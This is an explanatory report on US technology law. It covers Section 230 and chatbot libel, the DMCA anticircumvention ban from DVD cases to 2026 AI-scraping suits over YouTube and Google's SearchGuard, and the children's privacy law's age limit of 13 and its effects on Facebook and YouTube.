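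Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a simple alternative in 2023, a bill to deny Section 230 protection in any claim involving generative AI. Cox and Wyden have both said that they do not think Section 230 covers chatbots. A blanket exclusion would remove the incentive for developers to leave a model alone, but Henderson and colleagues point out that it could also hide true information, such as a sexual predator's record. No technique prevents every false statement, so a developer might train its model to say only flattering things about people, or nothing at all.

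Without Section 230, a plaintiff would still have to prove a case against a developer. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely connected with embezzlement. She decided the case under ordinary libel law and gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that the system makes mistakes.

Henderson and colleagues prefer a middle course that would protect developers who follow good industry practice and hold others liable for false statements that such practice could have prevented. They also suggest reading Section 230(c)(2), which courts have seldom needed, to mean that a good-faith effort to remove false statements cannot increase a developer's liability. They doubt that courts would extend this protection to a model whose answers the company had largely written itself.

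## 1998 to 2026: The ban on breaking digital locks, from DVDs to AI training data

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it illegal to break a digital lock on a copyrighted work, often even if the person never infringes the copyright. Congress passed the Act in 1998 to protect films, music and software from piracy. Manufacturers later used the section against makers of rival printer cartridges and garage-door remotes. Record companies, YouTube creators and Reddit now use it against AI companies that copy material from pages anyone can open.

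### The piracy alarm and the treaty

Cassette recordings lost quality each time they were copied, but digital copies are identical to the original, and by the mid-1990s one person could send them to thousands of strangers over the internet. Film studios and record companies planned to encrypt their products, but they expected programmers to break the encryption and share the method.

In 1995 Bruce Lehman, who ran the US Patent and Trademark Office, led a government task force that proposed banning devices for breaking digital locks. The resulting bills stalled in Congress. Lehman then took the idea to Geneva, where governments were negotiating a copyright treaty at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency.

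The treaty of December 1996 requires its members to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against people who bypass technical protection to do things that neither the author nor the law permits. Congress could have met this duty by punishing only those who broke a lock to infringe copyright. EFF's *Unintended Consequences*, a critical list of disputes under the section, points out that Congress went further. A House committee compared bypassing a lock to "breaking into a locked room" to get a copy of a book, in a passage that the legal directory Chambers (2026) quotes.

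Critics warned at the time that the ban would reach beyond piracy. *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* (Jeweler, 2004), a report for Congress, quotes a letter from copyright professors that a House committee printed in 1998. The professors wrote that the bill would create "paracopyright", a set of rules for conduct that copyright law had traditionally not regulated.

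The industry's fear of piracy was justified. Napster, the first popular program for swapping songs, appeared in 1999, and American record companies' revenue fell by roughly half over the next fifteen years, though economists disagree about how much of the fall piracy caused. But most of the songs on Napster came from CDs, which had no encryption. People could copy them without breaking a digital lock, so section 1201 did nothing to stop the largest outbreak of piracy of its time.

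### What the section prohibits

The law treats access controls and copy controls differently. An access control, such as encryption or a password, limits who can access a work. A copy control lets people watch or listen but stops them from making copies.

| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing it | Illegal, section 1201(a)(1) | Not illegal in itself |
| Making or supplying tools to bypass it | Illegal, section 1201(a)(2) | Illegal, section 1201(b) |

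Copying a work may be fair use, which is lawful use for purposes such as criticism or teaching, so Congress did not ban people from bypassing copy controls. If the copying is not fair use, the copyright owner can sue for ordinary infringement.

A person who breaks an access control violates the law as soon as the lock opens. A film teacher who decrypts a DVD to show a thirty-second scene may be making fair use of the scene, but the decryption is illegal unless an exemption covers it. A company that sells the decryption program is liable even if all its customers are film teachers. Courts can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and someone who violates the ban willfully and for profit can go to prison for up to five years.

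### DVDs

Film studios scrambled the contents of DVDs and gave the keys only to manufacturers who accepted a license. Licensed players could show a film but not copy it. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous programmers released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled the discs. Its defenders said people needed it to play DVDs on computers running Linux, for which no licensed player existed.

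Eight studios sued *2600*, a hacker magazine that had posted the program while covering the controversy. Nobody accused the magazine of copying a film. A federal judge ordered it to stop publishing the program or linking to it, and the Second Circuit upheld the order in 2001. The appeals court held that fair use does not guarantee anyone a copy in their preferred format, and said that a critic who wanted an excerpt could point a camera at the screen.

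Later defendants argued that people who had bought a disc were entitled to break its digital lock. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument from VidAngel, a service that let customers stream films without the swearing or nudity. Judge Saylor (2026) explained in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* that the court ruled this way because the studios had authorized access only through a licensed player, and VidAngel had used another method.

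These cases were close to what Congress had in mind, but free DVD-copying programs have been easy to find ever since, despite the bans. Commercial products largely disappeared, including those of 321 Studios, a Missouri company that closed in 2004 after courts stopped it from selling DVD-copying software. The ban probably kept copying software out of ordinary shops, which may have helped film studios somewhat, but people willing to search for a program could still copy DVDs.

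### Printer cartridges, garage doors and a video game

Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them. The printer would not work unless a chip in the cartridge exchanged the right code with it. Static Control Components made a chip that imitated this exchange so that other companies could refill and sell the cartridges. Lexmark sued, claiming that the chip bypassed a lock on two copyrighted programs, one that ran the printer and one that estimated how much toner was left.

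The trial judge agreed with Lexmark and blocked sales of the chip in 2003, but the Sixth Circuit reversed the order in October 2004. According to Jeweler, the appeals court thought the short toner program was probably too functional for copyright to protect. It also found that anyone who bought a printer could read the other program straight from its memory, without any code from a cartridge. The judges compared Lexmark's code to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. They added that copyright law does not protect a company's market for toner.

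Chamberlain made garage-door openers whose remotes sent a new code each time. Skylink sold a universal remote that could open the same doors, and Chamberlain claimed that it bypassed an access control on the software inside the opener. The Federal Circuit appeals court ruled for Skylink in August 2004. It held that a plaintiff must show a reasonable relationship between the unauthorized access and a right that copyright protects, such as the right to copy, and that homeowners who opened their own garages did not infringe any copyright. The judges observed that Chamberlain's reading of the law would let any manufacturer put a copyrighted sentence in its product, protect it with trivial encryption and sue competitors whose accessories worked with the product.

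Six years later the Ninth Circuit disagreed, in a case about the online game *World of Warcraft*. MDY Industries sold Glider, a program that played the tedious early levels for its users. Blizzard, the game's publisher, ran software called Warden that detected such programs and cut them off from its servers. The court held that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. It still held MDY liable for supplying a tool that bypassed an access control.

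The judges based this on the statute's wording, which refers to a "right of a copyright owner" in the ban on tools for defeating copy controls but only to a protected work in the bans that concern access controls. They concluded that Congress had created "a new anticircumvention right", as quoted in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims* (Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues, 2026). The court did accept Lexmark's back-door point for the game's code and individual pictures and sounds, which players could reach on their own computers. It found that Warden protected only the live experience of the game, which existed only while a player was connected.

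Appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to infringement. The Federal Circuit required a connection in *Chamberlain*, the Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY*, and the Sixth Circuit considered in *Lexmark* whether the lock actually closed off the work. The Federal Circuit's view of copyright law does not bind the other appeals courts, and the Supreme Court has never interpreted the provision.

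Lexmark and Chamberlain were clearly trying to repurpose the law, and the professors had warned of such uses in general terms in their 1998 letter. Both companies lost, so judges mostly contained this effect. But Static Control could not sell its chip for about twenty months, and a company with less money might have settled.

### Researchers who kept quiet

In September 2000 a music-industry group challenged the public to remove the hidden marks it planned to put in digital songs. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues succeeded. The group then threatened them with liability under the DMCA, and they withdrew their paper from a conference. They published part of the work after filing a lawsuit. In July 2001 federal agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who was in the United States to speak at a conference. He had worked on software that removed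 restrictions from Adobe's electronic books. He spent several weeks in jail, and a jury acquitted his employer the next year.

EFF lists many similar incidents. J. Alex Halderman, a graduate student at Princeton, found security holes in the copy protection on dozens of Sony BMG's music CDs but spent several weeks consulting lawyers before publishing. The publisher John Wiley & Sons commissioned a book about flaws in Microsoft's Xbox, then dropped it. In 2002 Richard Clarke, the White House's cybersecurity chief, said many people had not realized that the law could have a "chilling effect on vulnerability research".

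EFF collected these examples to argue for changing the law, so they cannot show how much research the section prevented. Several of the companies withdrew their threats after newspapers reported them. Still, Wiley's decision to drop the book rather than risk a lawsuit looks like over-compliance.

### The exemptions

Congress put several permanent exceptions into the section, including ones for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together. Researchers found them too narrow to rely on. Congress also created a procedure for temporary exemptions. Every three years the US Copyright Office invites petitions from people who say that the ban prevents them, or soon will prevent them, from using some class of works lawfully. Opponents reply, the head of the Office makes recommendations, and the Librarian of Congress decides which exemptions to grant for the next three years.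 Until 2018, supporters who wanted to renew an exemption had to prove the whole case again, but the Office now has a shorter procedure for renewing exemptions that nobody seriously opposes.

In 2000 the Librarian of Congress approved only two exemptions from the ban. One allowed researchers to examine the lists of websites that filtering software blocks, and it lapsed in 2006. The Copyright Office refused a request to cover research on copy-protected CDs in 2003 but accepted one in 2006, after the Sony BMG affair made the danger obvious. In 2015 an exemption followed for security research on a wide range of consumer devices, cars and medical implants.

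The procedure was also erratic for mobile phones. Exemptions in 2006 and 2010 let owners unlock their phones to use them with another carrier. The Librarian ended the exemption for newly bought phones in 2012, and more than 114,000 people petitioned the White House. Congress restored the exemption by statute in 2014 and let owners have someone else do the unlocking.

Repair became the main dispute as manufacturers put software into more products. John Deere told the Copyright Office in 2015 that farmers had only an implied license to use the software in their tractors. The Librarian granted an exemption for repairing cars and tractors that year. Later rounds added phones and home appliances, then most consumer devices and medical equipment. In 2024, after a campaign about McDonald's ice-cream machines, the Librarian approved repairs to commercial food equipment in shops and restaurants. The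 Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission had supported a broader exemption for industrial machinery, but the Librarian refused it.

A repair exemption lets someone bypass a lock, but the Librarian cannot exempt anyone from the bans on supplying tools. A farmer may therefore break the lock on a tractor's software to repair it, while a company that sells the farmer a program for doing so can still be breaking the law. Few farmers can write such a program themselves. In 2018 the Copyright Office removed wording that required owners to do the work personally, but it would not promise that repair shops were safe, because the tool bans also cover services.

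Matthew Green and Andrew Huang, two researchers who wanted to publish such tools, argued that the section violated the First Amendment. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected their challenge to the law as a whole.

Section 1201 is only one obstacle to repair. Manufacturers can also refuse to sell parts or manuals, or design a machine to reject a part until the company's technician registers it. Several states have passed laws requiring manufacturers to share parts and tools. These laws help, even though states cannot change the federal ban. Nobody has isolated how much Section 1201 adds to the price of a repair.

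### AI researchers' request in 2024

In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models to test them for bias and other harmful behavior. Security companies, researchers, and the Justice Department's computer-crime section supported the request. They pointed out that the existing exemption covers security flaws, but a model that gives racist advice may not have one.

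The Copyright Office agreed that the research was important but recommended against an exemption, and the Librarian refused it. Most of the problems the researchers described were suspended accounts, limits on how many questions they could send, and terms of service that prohibit certain tests. The Office concluded that these obstacles came from the companies that run the models, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not remove them.

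The Office's finding was reasonable given the evidence, but it did not establish that researchers' methods were legal, and it does not stop a company from suing them. An exemption would have settled the legal question for three years, though companies could still have closed researchers' accounts. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Whether the locks helped legal sales

Defenders of the section argue that companies would not have sold films and music in digital form without a law against breaking their locks. DVDs became one of Hollywood's largest sources of income in the early 2000s. Apple opened its iTunes music store in 2003 with encrypted songs because the big record companies required it. In a 2017 review, the Copyright Office found the basic structure of the section sound and recommended only limited changes.

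The argument is most convincing for subscriptions. A streaming service could hardly charge by the month if customers could keep everything they played and then cancel. Encryption makes that difficult, and the ban on tools for breaking it keeps mainstream products from offering an easy way to save the files. Congress wanted a legal market for digital works, so this counts as an intended benefit, although no study has compared it with what would have happened under a narrower law.

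In a 2007 open letter, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, wrote that online stores had sold fewer than 2 billion songs with digital locks in 2006, while record companies had sold more than 20 billion songs without them on CD. The four largest record companies then dropped the locks from downloads at different times, which created a natural experiment. In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018), Laurina Zhang found that removing the locks raised digital album sales by about 10 percent on average. Sales of less popular albums rose by about 30 percent, while those of the best sellers hardly changed.

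Zhang's result suggests that by the late 2000s the locks were costing record companies more sales than they protected. It doesn't show that the companies would have allowed an online store to open without locks in 2003. It is also weak evidence about films, which most people watch once.

### YouTube's rolling cipher

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies began to face claims under section 1201 over material that anyone can see for free. Chambers counted more than twenty suits by May 2026 over the automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which tracks copyright suits against AI companies, suggests one reason is that few YouTubers register their works, which American creators must do before they can sue for infringement. A claim under section 1201 needs no registration and has its own fixed damages.

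Many of these suits concern what the plaintiffs call YouTube's rolling cipher. According to the record companies' complaint against the AI music company Suno, the page where a video plays has a visible address, but the recording itself is at a hidden address that YouTube scrambles with a method that changes from time to time. Suno said it had collected audio from YouTube with free programs such as YT-DLP, which can find and save the file.

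Suno argued that because anyone can listen to the songs on YouTube, the cipher is a copy control, which is legal to bypass. The record companies compared the cipher to DVD encryption. On August 18, 2026, Saylor let them add the claim to their suit. He reasoned that an access control need not keep most people out and that a free service can have one. Otherwise, he wrote, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a player with every disc. He also found *Lexmark* different, because nobody had suggested a way to reach the recordings without YouTube's player.

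But this was a pleading-stage ruling, in which a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they would be a violation. Saylor noted that nobody had yet established how YT-DLP works. If it uses a key that YouTube issues, Suno may not have circumvented anything. Courts have held that someone who logs in with another person's password does not violate section 1201, because the lock works as designed.

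Other judges reached similar results at the same stage. In April, Hellerstein's *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) allowed record companies to pursue a claim against Udio, another AI music company, though the New York judge said he needed more facts to decide what kind of lock the cipher was. In early October a California judge refused to dismiss a suit accusing ByteDance, TikTok's owner, of scraping millions of YouTube videos to train its video models. The judge found it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reported that Snap and Apple must also face claims over YouTube videos. None of these rulings decides that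 an AI company broke the law.

The theory also applies to people who have nothing to do with AI. In January 2026 a magistrate judge in California let a YouTuber's claim proceed against another who had taken clips from their videos, and held that the videos could have an access control even though the public could watch them. McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”*, objected that section 1201 was displacing the copyright rules for public material. A commentator who saves a short clip to criticize it could have a good fair-use defense to infringement and still be liable for how they obtained it.

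### Yout v. RIAA

*Yout v. RIAA* could settle much of this for New York and Connecticut. Yout runs a website that saves the audio or video from YouTube pages. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) had Google remove many of Yout's links from search results, so in 2020 Yout asked a Connecticut court to declare its service legal.

The judge dismissed the case in 2022, again at the pleading stage. He based his inference that YouTube had an access control on its terms of service, the missing download button and the need to change a value in a web address to get the whole file. Yout and its supporters argued on appeal that a missing button is not a lock, and that the reasoning threatens many useful programs that work similarly. In a later brief, Yout (2025) told the appeals court that YouTube "employs no access controls". The RIAA replied that the right to watch a stream does not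 include a right to download the file, according to Van der Sar (2025) in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*.

Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc* reported that one judge spoke of the appeal's "big stakes" when the Second Circuit heard it in February 2024. The court had not ruled as of May 2026. Suno and Udio had filed a joint brief supporting neither side, because a broad decision about YouTube could largely determine the claims against them.

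### Google's SearchGuard

In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which tests unfamiliar visitors who search on Google. An ordinary browser completes the test without the user noticing. Programs that send searches in bulk usually fail it, and Google then refuses to show them results. SerpApi, a Texas company with about 42 employees, sells automated access to Google's results. Google accused it of disguising its programs as people and of sharing the solution to one test with browsers that had never taken it.

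Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi on July 20, 2026, at the pleading stage. Google had described its results as public information arranged by relevance, with a side panel that sometimes contains licensed pictures. The judge held that SearchGuard does not control access to a copyrighted work when the results contain no copyrighted material, and she permanently dismissed that part of the suit. For pages with licensed pictures, Google had not shown that the owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect them, but she let it try again. She also rejected SerpApi's argument that only copyright owners can sue, and found that Google had adequately described circumvention, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026).

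Eleven days later Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York allowed Reddit's main claims over the same system to continue, also at the pleading stage. Reddit, which licenses its users' posts to Google, had sued SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity for taking the posts from Google's results. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleged that SerpApi and two other companies had collected almost three billion results pages with Reddit material in two weeks. At the minimum of $200 per act, damages could in theory approach $600 billion. A court is unlikely to award that much, but a fraction of it would bankrupt a small company.

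Engelmayer held that SearchGuard can be an access control even though people can read the same pages freely. He compared it to a door with face recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors. He thought the copyright owner need only authorize protective measures in general, and Reddit had described contracts that required Google to guard its material. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, Google had not given such details in the complaint dismissed on July 20. Engelmayer dismissed a separate claim under the ban on tools for defeating copy controls, since SearchGuard doesn't limit what people do with a page once they have it. He declined to choose between *Chamberlain* and *MDY* because he thought Reddit had adequately connected the circumvention with infringement.

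The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the plaintiffs had described different facts. On August 10, Google tried to supply the missing facts with an amended complaint based on three licensing contracts, one of them with Reddit, according to PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* (2026). SerpApi's reply (2026) called the agreements "undisclosed and unquoted". On November 9, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the new complaint too. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that she gave Google until November 30 to add the missing details about licenses and copyright ownership, and stresses that she did not declare scraping legal.

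Section 1201 does not protect mere requests that programs stay away. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists pages automated visitors should avoid. In December 2025 a New York judge dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring these instructions, and compared them to a "keep off the grass" sign. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, described the decision as the first of its kind in an AI copyright case. By contrast, a California court accepted in 2007 that a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines, could be an access control on Ticketmaster's website. That reasoning depended partly on programs being unable to solve the puzzles.

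These cases give website owners a reason to put tests in front of public pages and to describe those tests in contracts as protection for copyrighted work. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* predicts that clear contracts of this kind will strengthen a company's claims. Researchers and small search tools could then face the same barrier as AI companies, as they could under broad readings of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, argues that scraping an open website should not count as circumvention, whatever tests the owner adds.

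The plaintiffs' strongest cases are closer to the purposes of 1998 than Masnick suggests. A company that downloads millions of songs without permission is copying on the scale that first alarmed the record industry. Google's suit looks much more like a repurposing of the law, because Google presented SearchGuard in its complaint mainly as a way to stop automated searches that were costing it money. No one in Congress in 1998 is known to have foreseen either kind of case.

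The disagreement between *Chamberlain* and *MDY* may matter most if courts decide that training an AI model on copyrighted works is fair use. Where *Chamberlain* applies, a developer could argue that circumvention without infringement is not a violation. Under *MDY*, a developer could win on fair use and still owe damages for every file it unlocked. Vandevelde and colleagues raise a further obstacle to circumvention claims, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, and circumvention without infringement may not cause one.

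## 1998 to 2026: The children's privacy law and the age limit of 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires commercial websites to get a parent's permission before they collect personal information from a child under 13. Most social networks have a minimum age of 13 because of this law, although Congress did not require one. Websites for children collected less data after the Act passed. General services banned younger children because that cost less than getting parents' permission, and millions of children joined anyway by giving a false birth date.

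### The marketing alarm and the choice of 13

In the mid-1990s, companies set up websites that offered children games and prizes in return for their names, addresses and interests. Parents had no say in this and often didn't know about it. In 1996 a Los Angeles television reporter ordered a list of thousands of local children from the marketing company Metromail, using the name of Richard Allen Davis, who was then on trial for murdering a 12-year-old girl, and Metromail sent it. The company had not gathered the data online, but the story made the trade in children's details look dangerous as well as distasteful.

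The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, then surveyed 212 children's websites. In June 1998 it reported that 89 percent collected personal information from children and fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control over it. Senators Richard Bryan and John McCain introduced a bill the next month. Congress passed it in October, in the same spending package as the Child Online Protection Act, the pornography law with a similar name.

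This was only partly a moral panic. The FTC's survey showed that the marketing practices were common. Legislators also hoped to prevent stalking and kidnapping, but they had much less evidence that criminals were finding children through website data.

Earlier versions of the bill used other ages. Edward Markey, then a congressman from Massachusetts, wanted 16. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2019 that he had thought 13 was too young but could not get a higher limit. Civil-liberties groups feared that a higher limit would stop teenagers from looking up health or family problems without their parents' knowledge. *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports that public-interest groups urged the committee to choose 13, but that the rest of the story is unclear.

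### Two triggers

The Act applies to a commercial service in either of two situations.

- **The service is directed at children.** The FTC looks at the subject matter, characters, music, advertising and audience. A service aimed mainly at children must treat every visitor as a child.
- **The service has actual knowledge that a user is under 13.** A general service has duties toward a child only once it knows the child's age. The Act does not require it to investigate.

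The service must then explain what data it collects, obtain "verifiable parental consent", and let parents see and delete the data. Parents can consent by signing a form, paying by card or calling trained staff, among other methods. Each violation can now cost the service more than $50,000.

These rules partly worked as Congress intended on websites made for children. A study by the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, found that data collection had declined significantly a year after the Act passed. Sites such as Club Penguin and Neopets removed some features or asked parents for consent, often by credit card.

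### Why a general service bans children and stops asking

Suppose a hundred 12-year-olds try to join a social network that earns $10 a year per user from advertising. The network has three options.

1. It can ask their parents. If 30 parents complete the process and each check costs $5, the network earns $150 and risks a penalty for every mistake.
2. It can check everyone's age and turn the children away. It then earns nothing from them, pays for checks on millions of adults, and loses the adults who find the check intrusive.
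3. It can ask for a birth date, refuse anyone who admits to being under 13, and ask nothing more. If 60 of the children return with an earlier birth year, the network earns $600. It owes their parents nothing, because it does not know that they are children.

The figures are invented, but the third option remains the most profitable unless getting parental consent is very cheap or few children lie. It is over-compliance, because the network refuses children it could lawfully admit with a parent's permission. It also discourages employees from looking into users' ages, since what they learn can create a legal duty. Prodigy faced a similar problem in 1995, when its efforts to screen posts made it liable for them.

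Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in 2011 that the company banned under-13s only because of the Act. Facebook deleted children's accounts when it learned of them, and one of its advisers put the number at 20,000 a day. The FTC considered false ages in its 2005 and 2010 reviews but recommended no action.

Legislators had expected the Act to leave children's access to online learning largely intact, so the bans were an unintended consequence.

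### The parents who helped

In July 2011 boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14 about Facebook. The last two columns below cover only parents whose child had an account.

| Child's age | Had an account | Parent knew at sign-up | Parent helped create it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 95% | 78% |
| 11 | 32% | 88% | 68% |
| 12 | 55% | 82% | 76% |
| 13 | 69% | 82% | 60% |
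| 14 | 78% | 88% | 47% |

Among parents who knew that their child had joined Facebook before 13, 68 percent had helped them join. Most of those who helped knew that Facebook had a minimum age. But many parents in the survey seem to have thought of it as something like a film rating. About a third of those who knew of an age limit thought it was a recommendation. When the researchers asked why it existed, parents mentioned adult content, bullying and predators, and only two mentioned privacy.

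The Act was meant to give parents control over their children's data. A parent who helped a child lie about their age gave up that control, because Facebook then treated the child as a teenager or an adult and did not have to let the parent inspect or delete that data.

The survey used a panel of volunteers, weighted to resemble American parents. It could not count children who had joined in secret. The researchers thought few had, because 45 percent of 12-year-old internet users in a Pew survey from the same period said they were on a social network, close to the share parents had reported.

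Pew's figure for 13-year-olds was 82 percent, which suggests that the ban kept many children out until they turned 13. In the parents' answers, the largest increase comes at 12, with no similar jump at 13. European data from 2010 offer some evidence that age limits keep children out, since more children under 13 generally used social networks in countries where the leading one had no age limit. The ban probably delayed some children from joining, but those who got past it lost the Act's protection.

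In the survey, 89 percent of parents thought Facebook should have a minimum age, and on average they suggested almost 15. But 93 percent said parents should have the final say over their own child. Asked to choose, 57 percent preferred limits on data collection even if social networks banned children as a result.

### How false ages exposed classmates

A ten-year-old who claimed to be 13 became an adult in Facebook's records at 15 and lost the extra protection it gave minors. When strangers searched for a high school's students, Facebook left registered minors out of the results, and a minor's public profile showed little more than a name and photograph.

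*Profiling high-school students with facebook* (Dey, Ding and Ross, 2013) showed how a stranger could use the accounts of children who had lied about their age to find those who had not. A shorter version, *The High-School Profiling Attack*, explains the method using one private school, where the researchers could identify the Facebook accounts of 325 of the 362 students.

The researchers searched for the school from two accounts and found 18 current students with public friend lists. Most were minors whom Facebook took for adults. The lists contained 6,282 people, including former students, relatives and friends from elsewhere. The researchers scored each person by the share of the known students in each school year who listed them as a friend. For example, someone who was friends with four of the five known students in one year was probably in that year too. The method worked even for students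 who hid their own friend lists, because their names still appeared on other people's.

After adding a few more known students and removing unlikely candidates, the researchers took the 400 people with the highest scores. These included 272 of the 325 students, or 84 percent, and the researchers identified the right school year for 92 percent of those 272. The other 128 people were not current students, though about half were former students. The process took fewer than 1,600 requests to Facebook. A stranger could then add a student's school, city, likely birth year and friends to the little that Facebook showed, and sometimes find a home address in voter records under a parent's name.

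The full study covered three schools and estimated how well the method would work without the Act. *Online Privacy Laws Put Children at Greater Risk of Predators, Phishing*, a press release from the researchers' university, NYU-Poly, reports that without the Act a stranger would have found significantly fewer minors and learned less about them. This is an estimate because nobody could observe Facebook in the United States without the Act.

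The study shows that the exposure was possible but does not show that criminals used it. Facebook's design was also partly responsible. Keith Ross, who led the research, said social networks could greatly improve children's privacy if users who hid their friend lists no longer appeared on their friends' lists. The researchers did not want governments to abandon children's privacy laws, but they thought lawmakers should consider what strangers can learn as well as what companies collect.

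### The YouTube settlement

In 2013 the FTC extended the definition of personal information to include persistent identifiers, such as the number in a cookie that lets a company recognize the same browser on different websites. Advertisers use these numbers to choose ads for each viewer, so children's services needed a parent's consent for personalized advertising. A free service could seldom justify the cost of getting that consent.

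YouTube required account holders to be at least 13 and called itself a site for a general audience. But its salespeople told Mattel that YouTube was the leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11, and told Hasbro that it was the "#1 website regularly visited by kids", according to Collins in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy*. The FTC used such statements as evidence of actual knowledge. In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million, including $34 million to New York State, and to make channel owners label videos directed at children.

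The FTC also warned that each channel owner counted as the operator of a separate service. An owner who mislabeled a video could in theory owe $42,530 for it, although YouTube controlled the data. In January 2020, YouTube turned off personalized ads, comments, notifications and several other features worldwide on videos made for children. Some of these changes probably went further than the Act required.

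### What happened to children's videos

Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, treated the change as a natural experiment. They followed 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020 and compared those that made videos for children with those that did not. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the second group's change over time from the first group's, which removes trends that affect both.

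The final version of *COPPAcalypse?*, published in *Management Science*, reports that creators of children's videos produced 18 percent less content (one draft abstract by Johnson and colleagues gives 13 percent). Views of their channels fell by 20 percent. The share of original content fell by 9 percent, as did viewers' ratings, and creators wrote captions by hand 28 percent less often. Some creators switched to videos for older audiences, and production and viewing became more concentrated among the largest children's channels.

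YouTube removed personalized advertising and the other features on the same day, so the researchers could not separate their effects. Creators had expected the loss of personalized advertising to matter most, and some who tested the change beforehand saw their ad prices fall by 60 to 90 percent.

The estimates also depend on the comparison group. Some viewers may have moved from children's channels to other channels, which would make the gap between the groups larger than the true loss. Schools closed about two months after the change, and the method assumes that without the change, the pandemic would have affected both groups alike. But a separate study by Kircher and Foerderer of 1,676 educational channels in several English-speaking countries found a similar drop in output.

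The study's largest omission is the value of the privacy that children gained. It counts videos and views, but not how many children advertisers stopped tracking or what harm that prevented. It also cannot show what children did with the time they no longer spent on these channels. The 20 percent drop in viewing could be a loss if they moved to worse videos, or a gain if they went outside.

Johnson and colleagues also cite two studies of children's apps that found similar effects. Both examined a 2019 ban on targeted advertising in these apps, which was also connected to the Act. Kircher and Foerderer found that developers invested less in their apps, and Hui and colleagues found that developers raised prices. A paid app may suit the Act's purposes better than one that makes money by tracking children, but higher prices are hardest on poorer families. Together, the studies are good evidence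 that limits on personalized advertising reduced the supply of free material for children, but they do not show that the limits were a mistake.

### The case for stronger enforcement

Child advocates blame these problems on companies that broke the law and on an agency that let them. Fairplay's *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* argues that Google caused the creators' difficulties by basing their income on illegal advertising for years. The group, which had helped bring the complaint against YouTube, also denied that children benefit from ever more videos. Google kept 45 percent of the advertising money, and Fairplay wanted it to give creators a larger share.

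The argument about income is persuasive. The study's baseline was output that unlawful ads had helped pay for, so part of the 18 percent might never have existed if the FTC had acted earlier. A company could reasonably expect to profit from ignoring the rules. Before the YouTube case, the FTC's largest penalty under the Act was $5.7 million, and even the $170 million YouTube penalty was about nine hours of revenue for Google's parent company.

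Enforcement cannot explain everything, however. Facebook's ban and its question about birth dates were lawful, and as long as the company did not know which users were lying, the FTC had little to enforce. Congress had written that gap into the Act. Stricter penalties might have made it worse by giving general services another reason to officially ban children and avoid learning more about those who stayed.

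### Recent penalties and the new rule

Penalties have grown since then. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $275 million. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million over videos that it had posted on YouTube without labeling them as made for children. This allowed YouTube to collect viewers' data and show them personalized ads. Disney had chosen a label for each channel instead of each video, and kept doing so after YouTube corrected more than 300 of its labels in 2020. The case shows that creators can be liable for data that YouTube collects, though the FTC pursued one of the world's largest media companies rather than a small creator.

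On August 21, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million settlement with TikTok. The government had accused the company of letting children under 13 get around the app's restricted "Kids Mode", according to MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026). TikTok did not have to admit liability. It would pay $300 million immediately and the remaining $100 million when a court ended a 2019 order against its predecessor, Musical.ly, over earlier violations of the Act.

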